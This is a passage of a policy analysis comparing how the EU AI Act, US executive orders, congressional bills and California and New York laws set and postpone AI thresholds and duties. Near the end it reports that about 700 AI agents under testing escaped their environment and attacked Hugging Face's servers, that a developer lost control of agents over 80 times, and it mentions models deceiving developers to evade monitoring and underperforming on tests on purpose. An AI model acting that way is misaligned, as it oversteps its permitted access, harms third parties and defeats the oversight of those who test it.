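A company that sells employers software for ranking job applicants by their CVs could tell more easily than most providers whether its product was high-risk under Article 6. Annex III names the filtering of job applications, and the European Commission's overview of the Act gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. The exemption would hardly help the company, since scoring applicants on their likely performance is profiling.

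| What the provider could know | August 2024 | February 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the tool is high-risk | Almost certainly yes | Almost certainly yes; the guidelines are overdue | Almost certainly yes; draft guidelines are available |
| When its duties begin | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026, unless an amendment passes first | 2 December 2027 |
| Which standards it can rely on | None, but they are due in eight months | None, after two missed deadlines | One, on quality management |

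In August 2024 the provider knew its duties in outline and had two years to prepare. It could reasonably have waited for the standards before redesigning its product, because they were due in April 2025, more than a year before the duties were to take effect.

Providers were in the hardest position in February 2026, six months before the legal deadline. To prepare for it, they had to choose their own tests for accuracy and bias without knowing whether those tests would satisfy a later standard. The Commission had already proposed an amendment to postpone the deadline by up to 16 months, so a provider that paid to prepare might spend money that a rival saved by waiting. But a provider that waited would be in breach on 2 August if the amendment failed.

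By December 2026, the provider has a firm date for when its duties start, a year away. It can build its internal procedures around EN 18286, but it still lacks standards on the technical requirements, and the Commission's guidance on monitoring systems after sale isn't due until three months before the duties start. Public bodies that use such a tool must assess its effect on fundamental rights, and the template they will have to use is also unfinished. Uuk reports that the Commission is taking comments on a draft until 15 January 2027.

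### The dispute over the delay

In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, signed an open letter asking the Commission for a two-year "clock-stop" on the main duties. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause or grace period. The Commission proposed the postponement four and a half months later.

Companies argued that they could not comply with duties that nobody had explained. How far this is true depends on the system. Standards are voluntary, and the Act lets the provider of a CV-screening tool assess its own compliance, so the provider could have documented a reasonable effort and defended it if challenged. This would have meant more cost and legal risk, as the legislators also said. Makers of biometric systems and some products had a stronger case. They may skip an outside assessment only if they have applied harmonised standards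 or common specifications. Without those, they needed an outside body, and the arrangements for approving such bodies were also late.

Critics replied that the institutions had missed their own deadlines and that companies had benefited. In November 2025, more than a hundred civil society groups called the Commission's wider package of digital amendments a historic rollback of digital rights. Job applicants rejected by software in 2026 and 2027 will not get the logs, bias checks or human oversight that the Act was meant to give them. They still have some protection from EU laws on discrimination and personal data, which already apply to hiring, but legislators passed the AI Act partly because they thought those laws insufficient.

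The critics' case is strongest for duties that never needed a standard. The Act requires employers that use a high-risk tool in hiring to tell applicants so, which they can do without any technical specification. Yet the Omnibus postponed this duty with the rest, because it moved whole sections of the Act at once. In their joint opinion of January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities had suggested keeping the original date for some duties, such as those on transparency. South Korea's ministry took another approach, letting the duties start on time but holding back the fines. Either approach would have given regulators some experience of the rules while the standards were being finished.

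For some systems the delay will last much longer than 16 months, because the duties do not apply to a system that was on the market before the start date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Under recital 39, a company that lawfully sells a single copy of a model before that date can go on selling identical copies without meeting the new requirements. The original Act had a similar exception, but the postponement gives companies another 16 months to qualify for it. A CV-screening tool launched in November 2027 and sold to private employers could stay outside the rules for years. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

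Vendors update most software often, so many of these tools may come under the rules sooner. That depends on what counts as a significant change in design, and regulators will have to decide whether retraining a model on new data is one.

### What the Omnibus leaves to delegated acts

The law that Parliament and the Council passed to deal with late rule-making also contains some new deferrals. The simplest concerns a list of AI types that outside assessors use when they apply for approval. The legislators included a first version, which applies until the Commission amends it.

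Another provision allows the Commission to relieve some Annex I products of requirements that other EU safety laws already cover. The European Parliament and Council gave it until 2 August 2027 to do this and set two conditions: the other law must protect people at least as well, and the overall level of protection must not fall. If the Commission misses the deadline, the products must meet the full requirements from August 2028. A delay would therefore not reduce public protection, and manufacturers have good reason to press the Commission to act on time.

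The Omnibus takes the opposite approach to machinery. It removes most machinery from the direct reach of the high-risk requirements and orders the Commission to write equivalent ones into the EU's separate machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. The legislators set this date to avoid a "legal gap", but the text provides no fallback if the Commission misses it. AI in a factory robot would then be subject to the machinery law's general safety rules, without the AI Act's requirements on data, logging and human oversight. Parliament and the Council can take up to four months to consider the Commission's rules, so the Commission needs to adopt them by the beginning of April 2028.

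## US federal policy: from an interim threshold to unpublished criteria

The 10^26 threshold that South Korea's ministry adopted, and that Erben and colleagues recommended to the European Commission, began as a stopgap in US *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. A president can use an executive order to direct federal agencies, but only under powers that the Constitution or Congress already provides, and a later president can revoke it unilaterally.

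### Interim values for models and clusters

Section 4.2 of the order required companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general models that could seriously threaten security, to tell the government about their training plans, their protection of model weights and their safety test results. It also required anyone who acquired a large computing cluster to report its location and computing power.

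The order left the Secretary of Commerce to define which models and clusters these were, after consulting the departments of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and then to update the definition regularly. It set no deadline for the first definition. Until the Secretary produced one, the duties applied to:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the sequences of DNA and proteins, with more than 10^23 operations
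- any cluster in a single data centre with networking above 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second.

Biological models are much smaller than chatbots, so all of them would have fallen below the general threshold. In 2024 the company EvolutionaryScale released ESM3, a protein model whose largest version took about 10^24 operations to train, ten times the biological threshold and a hundredth of the general one.

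The cluster threshold fits the general model threshold fairly well. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second in a number format common in training, so the threshold corresponds to roughly 100,000 of these chips. At full speed, such a cluster would need

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds

to train a reportable model, which is about 12 days. At a more realistic 40% of peak speed it would need about 29 days. Officials would therefore learn who could train such a model within a month or so, even if the owner had not announced any plans. The definition had one flaw, which was that it didn't specify a number format. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so an owner counting those would reach the threshold with only 50,000 chips.

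These values could work from the start because a company could calculate them from its own plans, without waiting for officials to design a test. The order also already specified what companies above the threshold had to report. The Commerce Department could compel answers under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government collect information from industry. The order gave the department 90 days to impose the reporting duties, and the White House announced on 29 January 2024 that the department had done so.

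The order does not explain the choice of 10^26. The figure was nearly five times Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, so the drafters were apparently aiming at the next generation of models. The threshold therefore imposed little burden when it was introduced, but it also got little testing. Grok-3, which exceeded it, came out only in February 2025, after the order had been revoked.

### A proposed rule and a revocation

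On 11 September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, published a proposed rule titled *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models and Computing Clusters*. The rule would have required companies to notify the bureau every quarter if they were carrying out activities above the thresholds or planned to within six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer.

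The bureau kept the 10^26 threshold for models. For clusters, it kept the capacity threshold at 10^20 and raised the networking speed threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. It accepted comments until 11 October, less than four weeks before the presidential election.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) recounts. The bureau had not yet issued a final rule, so without the interim values the reporting duties would have covered no model during the nearly 15 months the order was in force. But because the duties came from an executive order rather than a statute, a new president could revoke them.

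### How the number spread

Other rule-makers had already begun to copy the figure. A week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued rules requiring a licence to export the weights of certain closed models (those whose weights the developer does not publish) trained with 10^26 operations or more. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding those rules.

A bipartisan group of senators proposed a framework in April 2024 with an initial threshold of 10^26. That December they introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, which would have set up a review office in the Commerce Department. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal used the same threshold in a 2025 bill, described in Captain Compliance's *Congress's AI Evaluation Act*, that would have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced models. California and New York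 put the threshold into state law.

The number was convenient to copy because legislators could cite a federal precedent instead of defending a new choice. But Biden's order also included an instruction to replace the number and then regularly update it, so anyone who copied only the number turned an explicit stopgap into something more permanent.

Federal departments could reasonably choose thresholds other than 10^26. In its 2024 rules on American investment in Chinese technology, the Treasury prohibited certain investments in AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 for systems trained mainly on biological sequences.

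The lower figure returned to Congress in the autumn of 2026 in a draft bill written by Anthropic. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected that a threshold of 10^25 would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The bill's threshold was public, unlike the one the executive branch was using by then.

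### The order of June 2026

Trump was due to sign a new AI order on 21 May 2026 but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a briefing by the lobbying firm BGR. He signed a milder version on 2 June. According to a commentary in the LessWrong post *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, the main change was a cut in the government review period from 90 days to 30.

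Section 3 of *Executive Order 14409* (2026) introduces the term "covered frontier model" without setting a compute threshold. The order gave several departments 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to determine the level at which a model is covered. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination after consulting other officials.

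This threshold is based on capability, so it targets danger more directly than the 10^26 threshold did, but it is narrow. It would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking, at least as the order is worded.

The departments also had to design a voluntary framework with developers, under which a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, which may come before the public release, though many accounts describe the period as 30 days before public release. A developer that lets its partners test a model for a month could start the government's review two months before the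 public release.

The order states that this section does not authorize a mandatory licence. It also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer cannot sue under it for an explanation of why a model is covered.

### What remains unpublished

The order requires the benchmarking process to be classified, though the government can share its assessments with developers "as appropriate". It does not require the framework, which covers matters like confidentiality, access and the choice of partners, to be classified. But the administration finalised the framework in early August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Three months later it was still refusing to release details, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on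 AI Testing Framework* (2026).

The resulting threshold is not quite a blank or a provisional value. The NSA's director may well have set it on time, and a developer whose model the government has assessed may know roughly where it lies. But for everyone else, including smaller developers, investors and congressional staff without clearances, it is effectively a blank, because they cannot tell which models it covers or whether it has changed.

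Secrecy also causes problems inside the companies. One objection in the same LessWrong post is that most employees of AI laboratories have no security clearance. An engineer may therefore have to build a model without knowing which test results would lead to government involvement.

### Restrictions that came before the threshold

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order and seven weeks before the threshold was due, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on 1 July. Lawfare gives this account in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

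The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of the model Claude Mythos 5. Everyone lost access to the models, possibly because a company with customers worldwide cannot easily and quickly identify which of them are American.

On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the federal government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company limited access under pressure from the administration. OpenAI said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", but considered it the best way to get the models to more people.

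The two cases involved different kinds of pressure. Just Security, a law and policy forum, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory licence without a statute, and that the June order invokes none. Export controls do have a statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It lets the Commerce Department restrict technology that it considers a threat to national security, and most of the usual requirements for public comment and court review do not apply. The department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. OpenAI, by contrast, agreed to a request, though it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

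Developers know that a compulsory measure is available, which changes how the "voluntary" framework works. The order allows a company to decline to give early access, but a company that does so risks a restriction after launch, when customers already depend on the model. Lawfare concludes that this is a licensing system in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, had made the same argument in *What Should Be Done* (2026) on the day OpenAI confirmed its limited release.

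The evidence for this comes from only two interventions, both in a single month before the framework existed. Sudden withdrawals might become rarer if the framework now lets companies resolve concerns before launch, but outsiders can't check whether it does because it isn't public.

### Reasons for discretion

The administration's stated aim was to address new national security risks without what the order calls "overly burdensome regulation". The order also refers to evolving capabilities, the usual reason for not fixing a threshold. BGR considers a voluntary framework a workable start, even for people who dislike the 30-day period.

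There is a reasonable case for keeping some of the benchmark secret. A public list of hacking tasks would show foreign governments what American officials can detect and which weaknesses worry them. It would also make it easier for developers to train models to underperform on purpose. Schools keep exam questions secret for a similar reason, but they publish the syllabus and the pass mark. The government could likewise describe the kinds of ability it measures, the consequences of a high score and how to contest one, without revealing the tasks.

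In August, five Democratic senators asked for a public framework in statute. They argued that clear standards "will strengthen, not weaken, national security", because American companies and their customers would know the rules (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). In announcing the letter, the Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner (2026) criticised the administration's "opaque standards" for judging a model's risk.

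Some critics suspected worse motives. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, suggests that the withdrawal had more to do with a long-running feud between the administration and Anthropic over military uses of its models than with real fear of this one. The restriction on GPT-5.6 two weeks later counts somewhat against this, since it affected Anthropic's main rival. Outsiders could have settled much of the question by comparing the model with published criteria, and the administration has no convincing way to rebut the suspicion without them.

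Some support for regulation came from within the AI industry. Transformer reports that Anthropic had argued for a government power to block unsafe releases. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), citing Politico, reports that some people in the industry had begun to miss Biden-style regulation. This is understandable, since Biden's order required companies above the threshold to submit reports, while under Trump's approach a company may lose its product launch over a threshold it cannot see.

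The White House has since set at least one public deadline. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

### Three proposals in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had proposed three substantial bills to replace this improvised system. Representative Lori Trahan has a revised version of the FRONTIER Act, which she and the Republican Jay Obernolte first introduced in July. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff, one of the five who signed the August letter, announced the MONITOR Act the next day. Maloy is a Republican, so the SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with support from both parties.

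All three proposals would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to run a system of evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much they leave for the regulator to decide.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
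| Condition for release | No general approval, but the government can block a dangerous model | Government approval | The model meets government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |
| Main matter left to the regulator | How to run the evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | What a model must show to get approval | The safety standards, and any limits on the pace of development |

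#### FRONTIER: duties in the statute, judgement by verifiers

The July version of the FRONTIER Act set many of its rules in the text itself. It based coverage on a company's spending on AI research and development, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, and gave larger developers heavier duties. Measuring spending avoids one weakness of measuring compute, since a company that finds a cheaper way to train a model stays covered if its overall budget is still large. But a small company with a dangerous model could fall outside the Act.

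The bill would have required all frontier developers to publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks by the time they deployed it. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) gives a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day. The bill also defined a "critical safety incident" by four triggers. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, another LessWrong post, three of these require no harm: unauthorised access to model weights, a model using deception to subvert its developer's controls, and loss of control over a model. A developer could apply most of that definition on the day the law took effect.

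Under the bill, private verifiers licensed by the regulator would decide the hardest question, whether a very large developer's safety framework was adequate to reduce catastrophic risk. In a defence of the bill, the Foundation for American Innovation argues that this is better than writing detailed technical standards into law, because capabilities and good practice change. The argument is plausible, but the bill would still leave "adequate" undefined. The word would mean whatever licensed verifiers accept, and developers would have a reason to prefer lenient ones. The drafters saw this danger and required Congress's audit office to report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent of the industry.

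Another worry was whether the regulator could carry out its role. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* makes that criticism in its title. The summary in PolicyRisk's *HR9925* includes one firm deadline, which requires a confidential channel for reporting incidents within 180 days of enactment. Setting up that channel is much easier than deciding what makes a verifier competent.

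#### MONITOR: no release without approval

Schiff's bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If Congress passed it, the requirement would at least have a statutory basis, and companies would know in advance that they needed permission.

The choice between requiring approval and only allowing the government to block a model determines who loses when officials are slow. A regulator without criteria or staff will let most models through if it has to act to stop a release, but if developers need its approval, it will keep models off the market unless the law treats silence as consent. Requiring approval protects the public better during delays, but it would make developers dependent on an office that does not exist yet, and the June restrictions show how much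 a few weeks can matter to them.

#### SAFE AI: broad powers after 18 months

The SAFE AI draft would leave the most to the regulator. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI-testing body, could require companies to set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources used to develop them. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The draft would leave CAISI to decide some of the largest questions in AI policy, and under the US limits on delegation, a court would want firm guidance from Congress on how to use these powers.

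In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs defends the flexibility by saying the bill is "built to adapt as the technology changes". Two parts of the proposal would make it less dependent on the regulator. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, and courts could begin to work out case by case what that means, as they do with the duty to drive at a reasonable speed. The Commerce Secretary could also issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law.

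Most of the other measures would start only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider the draft's biggest problem. If training compute kept growing four- to fivefold a year, it would be about 8 to 11 times higher by then, so standards written for the models available at enactment would need revising before anyone had to follow them. A regulator needs time to hire evaluators and consult on standards, as the EU's experience with high-risk systems shows. Congress could shorten the wait by writing simple interim standards into the bill, as Biden's order did with its thresholds. During the delay, the main federal protection would be the emergency power, held by the same department that withdrew Anthropic's models in June.

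#### State law as the fallback

None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. This was a major change for the FRONTIER Act, whose July version would have stopped states from passing new laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting by frontier developers. If the federal regulator had then been slow to write its rules, states could not have passed their own in the meantime. Under the current proposals, developers would still have to obey state rules while the federal ones were unfinished. The drawback is that companies would have to follow several sets of rules at once.

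Any bill that the present Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce their bills in the next Congress. Democrats will control that Congress, but Trump can veto what it passes. If a bill with the SAFE AI draft's timetable became law in March 2027, most of its duties would begin in September 2028.

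## California and New York: thresholds in statute, details left to companies

The three federal proposals would leave some state laws in place, including California's and New York's rules for frontier developers. Both states use the 10^26 figure from Biden's executive order. The order required the Commerce Department to keep updating it, and California's legislature first passed a bill that would have given a state agency a similar job. The governor vetoed that bill, and under the law that replaced it, only the legislature can change the threshold.

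### SB 1047 and the agency's power

The California legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, in August 2024. According to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024), the bill would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) would have created another covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

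Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

The compute figures were provisional. The state's Government Operations Agency had to update them by regulation by 1 January 2027 and every year after. It had to consider how much compute had gone into models reasonably likely to cause critical harm, the thresholds in federal rules, and the views of academics, companies and open-source developers. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models then had to approve the regulation. One seat was for someone from the AI industry, though no member could have a financial interest in a company the board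 regulated. If the agency missed its deadline, the old figures stayed in force.

On paper this was much better than the EU's duty to revise its threshold "when necessary", because it had a date, criteria and a fallback that kept the duties in force. But the agency could not change the $100 million condition, as the legal blog Inside Global Tech points out. That figure would have risen only with inflation.

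The cost condition could exclude models that exceeded the compute threshold. One of the European Commission's examples assumes that Nvidia H100 chips run at half of peak speed. At that rate, 10^26 operations take about 57 million chip-hours, which cost $100 million if a chip rents for about $1.76 an hour. At $1 an hour, a developer could use almost 1.8 × 10^26 operations before the law applied. At $2.50, the agency could have lowered the compute threshold to about 7 × 10^25, but lowering it further would have had no effect, because models below that level would have cost less than $100 million.

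So the agency could have raised the threshold by any amount but could hardly have lowered it. The blogger thezvi made a similar complaint in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* when legislators added the cost condition. He thought the condition made the 10^26 requirement irrelevant and meant the bill would become weaker over time instead of stricter.

### The objections and the veto

Opponents disliked the agency's power because it could later bring more companies under the law without another vote by legislators. Start-ups and open-source developers had the most reason to worry, since they could not easily predict what a future regulator would do. The cost condition answered much of this objection, because a company that never spent $100 million on training a model, or $10 million on fine-tuning a covered one, would have stayed outside the law whatever the agency decided.

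Some of the opposition concerned the proposed regulator. Earlier versions of the bill would have created a Frontier Model Division, which Anthropic asked legislators in July 2024 to remove. They removed it in August and left the rule-making to the existing agency and the new board.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected mainly to regulating models by size. He thought a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

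Newsom's argument about small models is sound but incomplete. He also wrote that "adaptability is critical" and that any framework must keep pace with the technology, but he didn't mention that SB 1047 required an agency to revise its threshold every year. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold but doesn't authorize any agency to revise it.

### SB 53 and the legislature's power

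The new law, Senate Bill 53, was also Wiener's and has applied since 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, with no cost condition. A foundation model is trained on broad data and designed for general use. Anyone who has trained a frontier model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has further duties.

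SB 53 divides frontier developers by revenue. Smaller ones must publish basic information about each new frontier model and report serious incidents, but the section on penalties mentions only large developers. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sold very little could therefore train a model as capable as anyone's and face no fine under the law for failing to report an incident.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of both kinds of developer. The California Governor's Office (2025) presented this as the part of the law that keeps it responsive. The department has to consider several things:

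- whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it
- how simple the definition is to apply
- whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered
- what stakeholders think, and what thresholds other rules use.

The department must also follow any definition the federal government adopts, as far as this is consistent with the purposes of SB 53. If Congress passed one of the current proposals with a different threshold, the department would have to consider recommending that threshold.

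These criteria are better than SB 1047's, but they guide only advice. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers the law covered. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the final votes, explains that legislators replaced this power with the department's report to address opposition. For the same reason, they dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

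| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes a new compute threshold | The Government Operations Agency | The Department of Technology |
| Who adopts it | The same agency, with the board's approval | The legislature and governor, by a new law |
| First deadline | 1 January 2027, for a binding regulation | 1 January 2027, for a recommendation |
| If nobody acts | 10^26 stays | 10^26 stays |

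A reasonable argument for keeping the decision with legislators is that the threshold determines which companies have duties at all, and voters can hold legislators responsible for that choice more easily than they can an agency. But this makes updates slower. California laws normally take effect on the 1 January after they pass, so even if the department recommends a new figure this month and the legislature adopts it in 2027, the change would usually apply only from January 2028. The legislature also doesn't have to vote on the recommendation or reply to it.

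### Companies set the capability thresholds

SB 53 uses compute to determine which models it covers. Compute doesn't establish which of those models are dangerous or what a developer should do about them, and the law leaves both questions to the company. A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects, including security for unreleased models, outside assessment and the risks of using its models internally. One of the ten is "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

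Legislators defined a catastrophe as a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must do so in one of three ways: by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or by evading its developer's or user's control. Legislators did not set the level of ability at which a company must start taking precautions. According to the committee's analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage these risks.

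A framework that leaves a threshold undefined might still comply. The company has to describe how it approaches defining thresholds, and a court could accept a description of how it plans to define them later.

SB 1047 would also have left developers to write their own protocols, but it would have set standards for those protocols. Each one would have had to be specific enough for an outsider to readily tell whether the developer had followed it, and an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year. A developer that wrote a careless protocol would have broken the law even if it followed every word. Under SB 53, a company that publishes a weak framework and follows it has probably complied.

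#### What happens when a framework changes

The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Nobody has to approve the change, and the law sets no standard for the justification. The law also doesn't forbid weakening a threshold just before a model would cross it.

The 30 days run from the change, so the law doesn't clearly require advance notice. A company could raise a threshold on 1 March, release a model under the new version on 10 March and publish its full explanation on 31 March, three weeks after the public started using the model. It would have to publish a report with the model summarising its assessment of catastrophic risks under the framework, and a careful reader might notice the change there.

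Companies may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Still, the law makes it harder to change a safety policy quietly. Since 2026, a large developer can be fined for failing to publish a material change to its policy.

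#### What the state can enforce

The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report a critical incident or breaks its own framework. A false statement is not a violation if it was reasonable and made in good faith. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue. SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of 10% of the cost of a model's training compute for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. That is at least $10 million for a model that met the $100 million condition.

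The last of the four grounds is the most unusual, because it makes a voluntary promise legally binding for as long as the promise stands. It also gives lawyers a reason to remove precise promises, since a company can be fined for breaking one but not for replacing it with a vague one. The state can check whether a company kept a commitment to hold back any model that scores above a certain level on a test, but a violation is very hard to prove if the company committed only to "consider appropriate mitigations".

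California has since begun to create outside bodies that could judge such promises. According to the California State Senate, SB 813, which Newsom signed in September 2026, sets up working groups to help identify safety standards and independent verification organisations to assess AI systems. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Taking part is voluntary, so a company with a weak framework can decline.

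### A hack that nobody had to report

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over roughly two and a half days. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the attack was the first big test of SB 53's incident rules, and that California said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

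The law's definition of a "critical safety incident" largely explains this. Of its four triggers, two require death or bodily injury, caused by stolen or altered model weights or by loss of control. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, for which the law sets a threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. The agents had got into another company's servers, but nobody was hurt and the known damage was far below $1 billion.

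Only the fourth trigger requires no harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It excludes deception during a test designed to bring it out. A lawyer could argue that this exclusion doesn't cover a test of hacking skill, because such a test isn't designed to bring out deception of the company running it, but the trigger has enough conditions to give a developer several defences.

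The gap was partly deliberate. According to the Assembly committee, the late concessions to opponents included narrowing some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours whenever a covered model's autonomous behaviour demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. That rule would have been easier to apply to the July attack, although the state would still have had to show that the models were large and expensive enough to be covered.

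In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which the company had once opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI wants developers to monitor for serious incidents while models are still in training or evaluation. The proposal would define these incidents as conduct that could bypass another party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would close the gap that the July attack exposed, but the definition closely follows the facts of that attack, so it might not cover an agent that deleted a hospital's records without reading them.

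### The suit against OpenAI

On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law as the basis for the case. Neither law was written for AI, and the complaint's heading does not cite SB 53.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and knowingly tested dangerous models in an environment they could escape. His accusation that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies resembles a claim under SB 53, which lets him fine a company for breaking its published framework. But he uses the accusation mainly to show that the company's public assurances were deceptive. He could still try to bring in a breach of SB 53 through California's unfair competition law, which also bans "unlawful" practices.

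The older laws let him seek more than fines, which are the only penalty under SB 53. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. He is also seeking fines of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026). The maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, or 400 times as much, though a court can count many violations under the older laws if a company misled many people.

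OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also says it has published detailed reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards. According to the complaint, however, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

The case shows that general law can serve as a fallback when a specialised statute has a gap, but a slow and uncertain one, because the court must decide after the event which safeguards were adequate. If Bonta wins, the judge may set requirements for OpenAI's tests that the legislature never wrote, and they would bind only OpenAI.

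### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, that version set a threshold of 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost, and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amended law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

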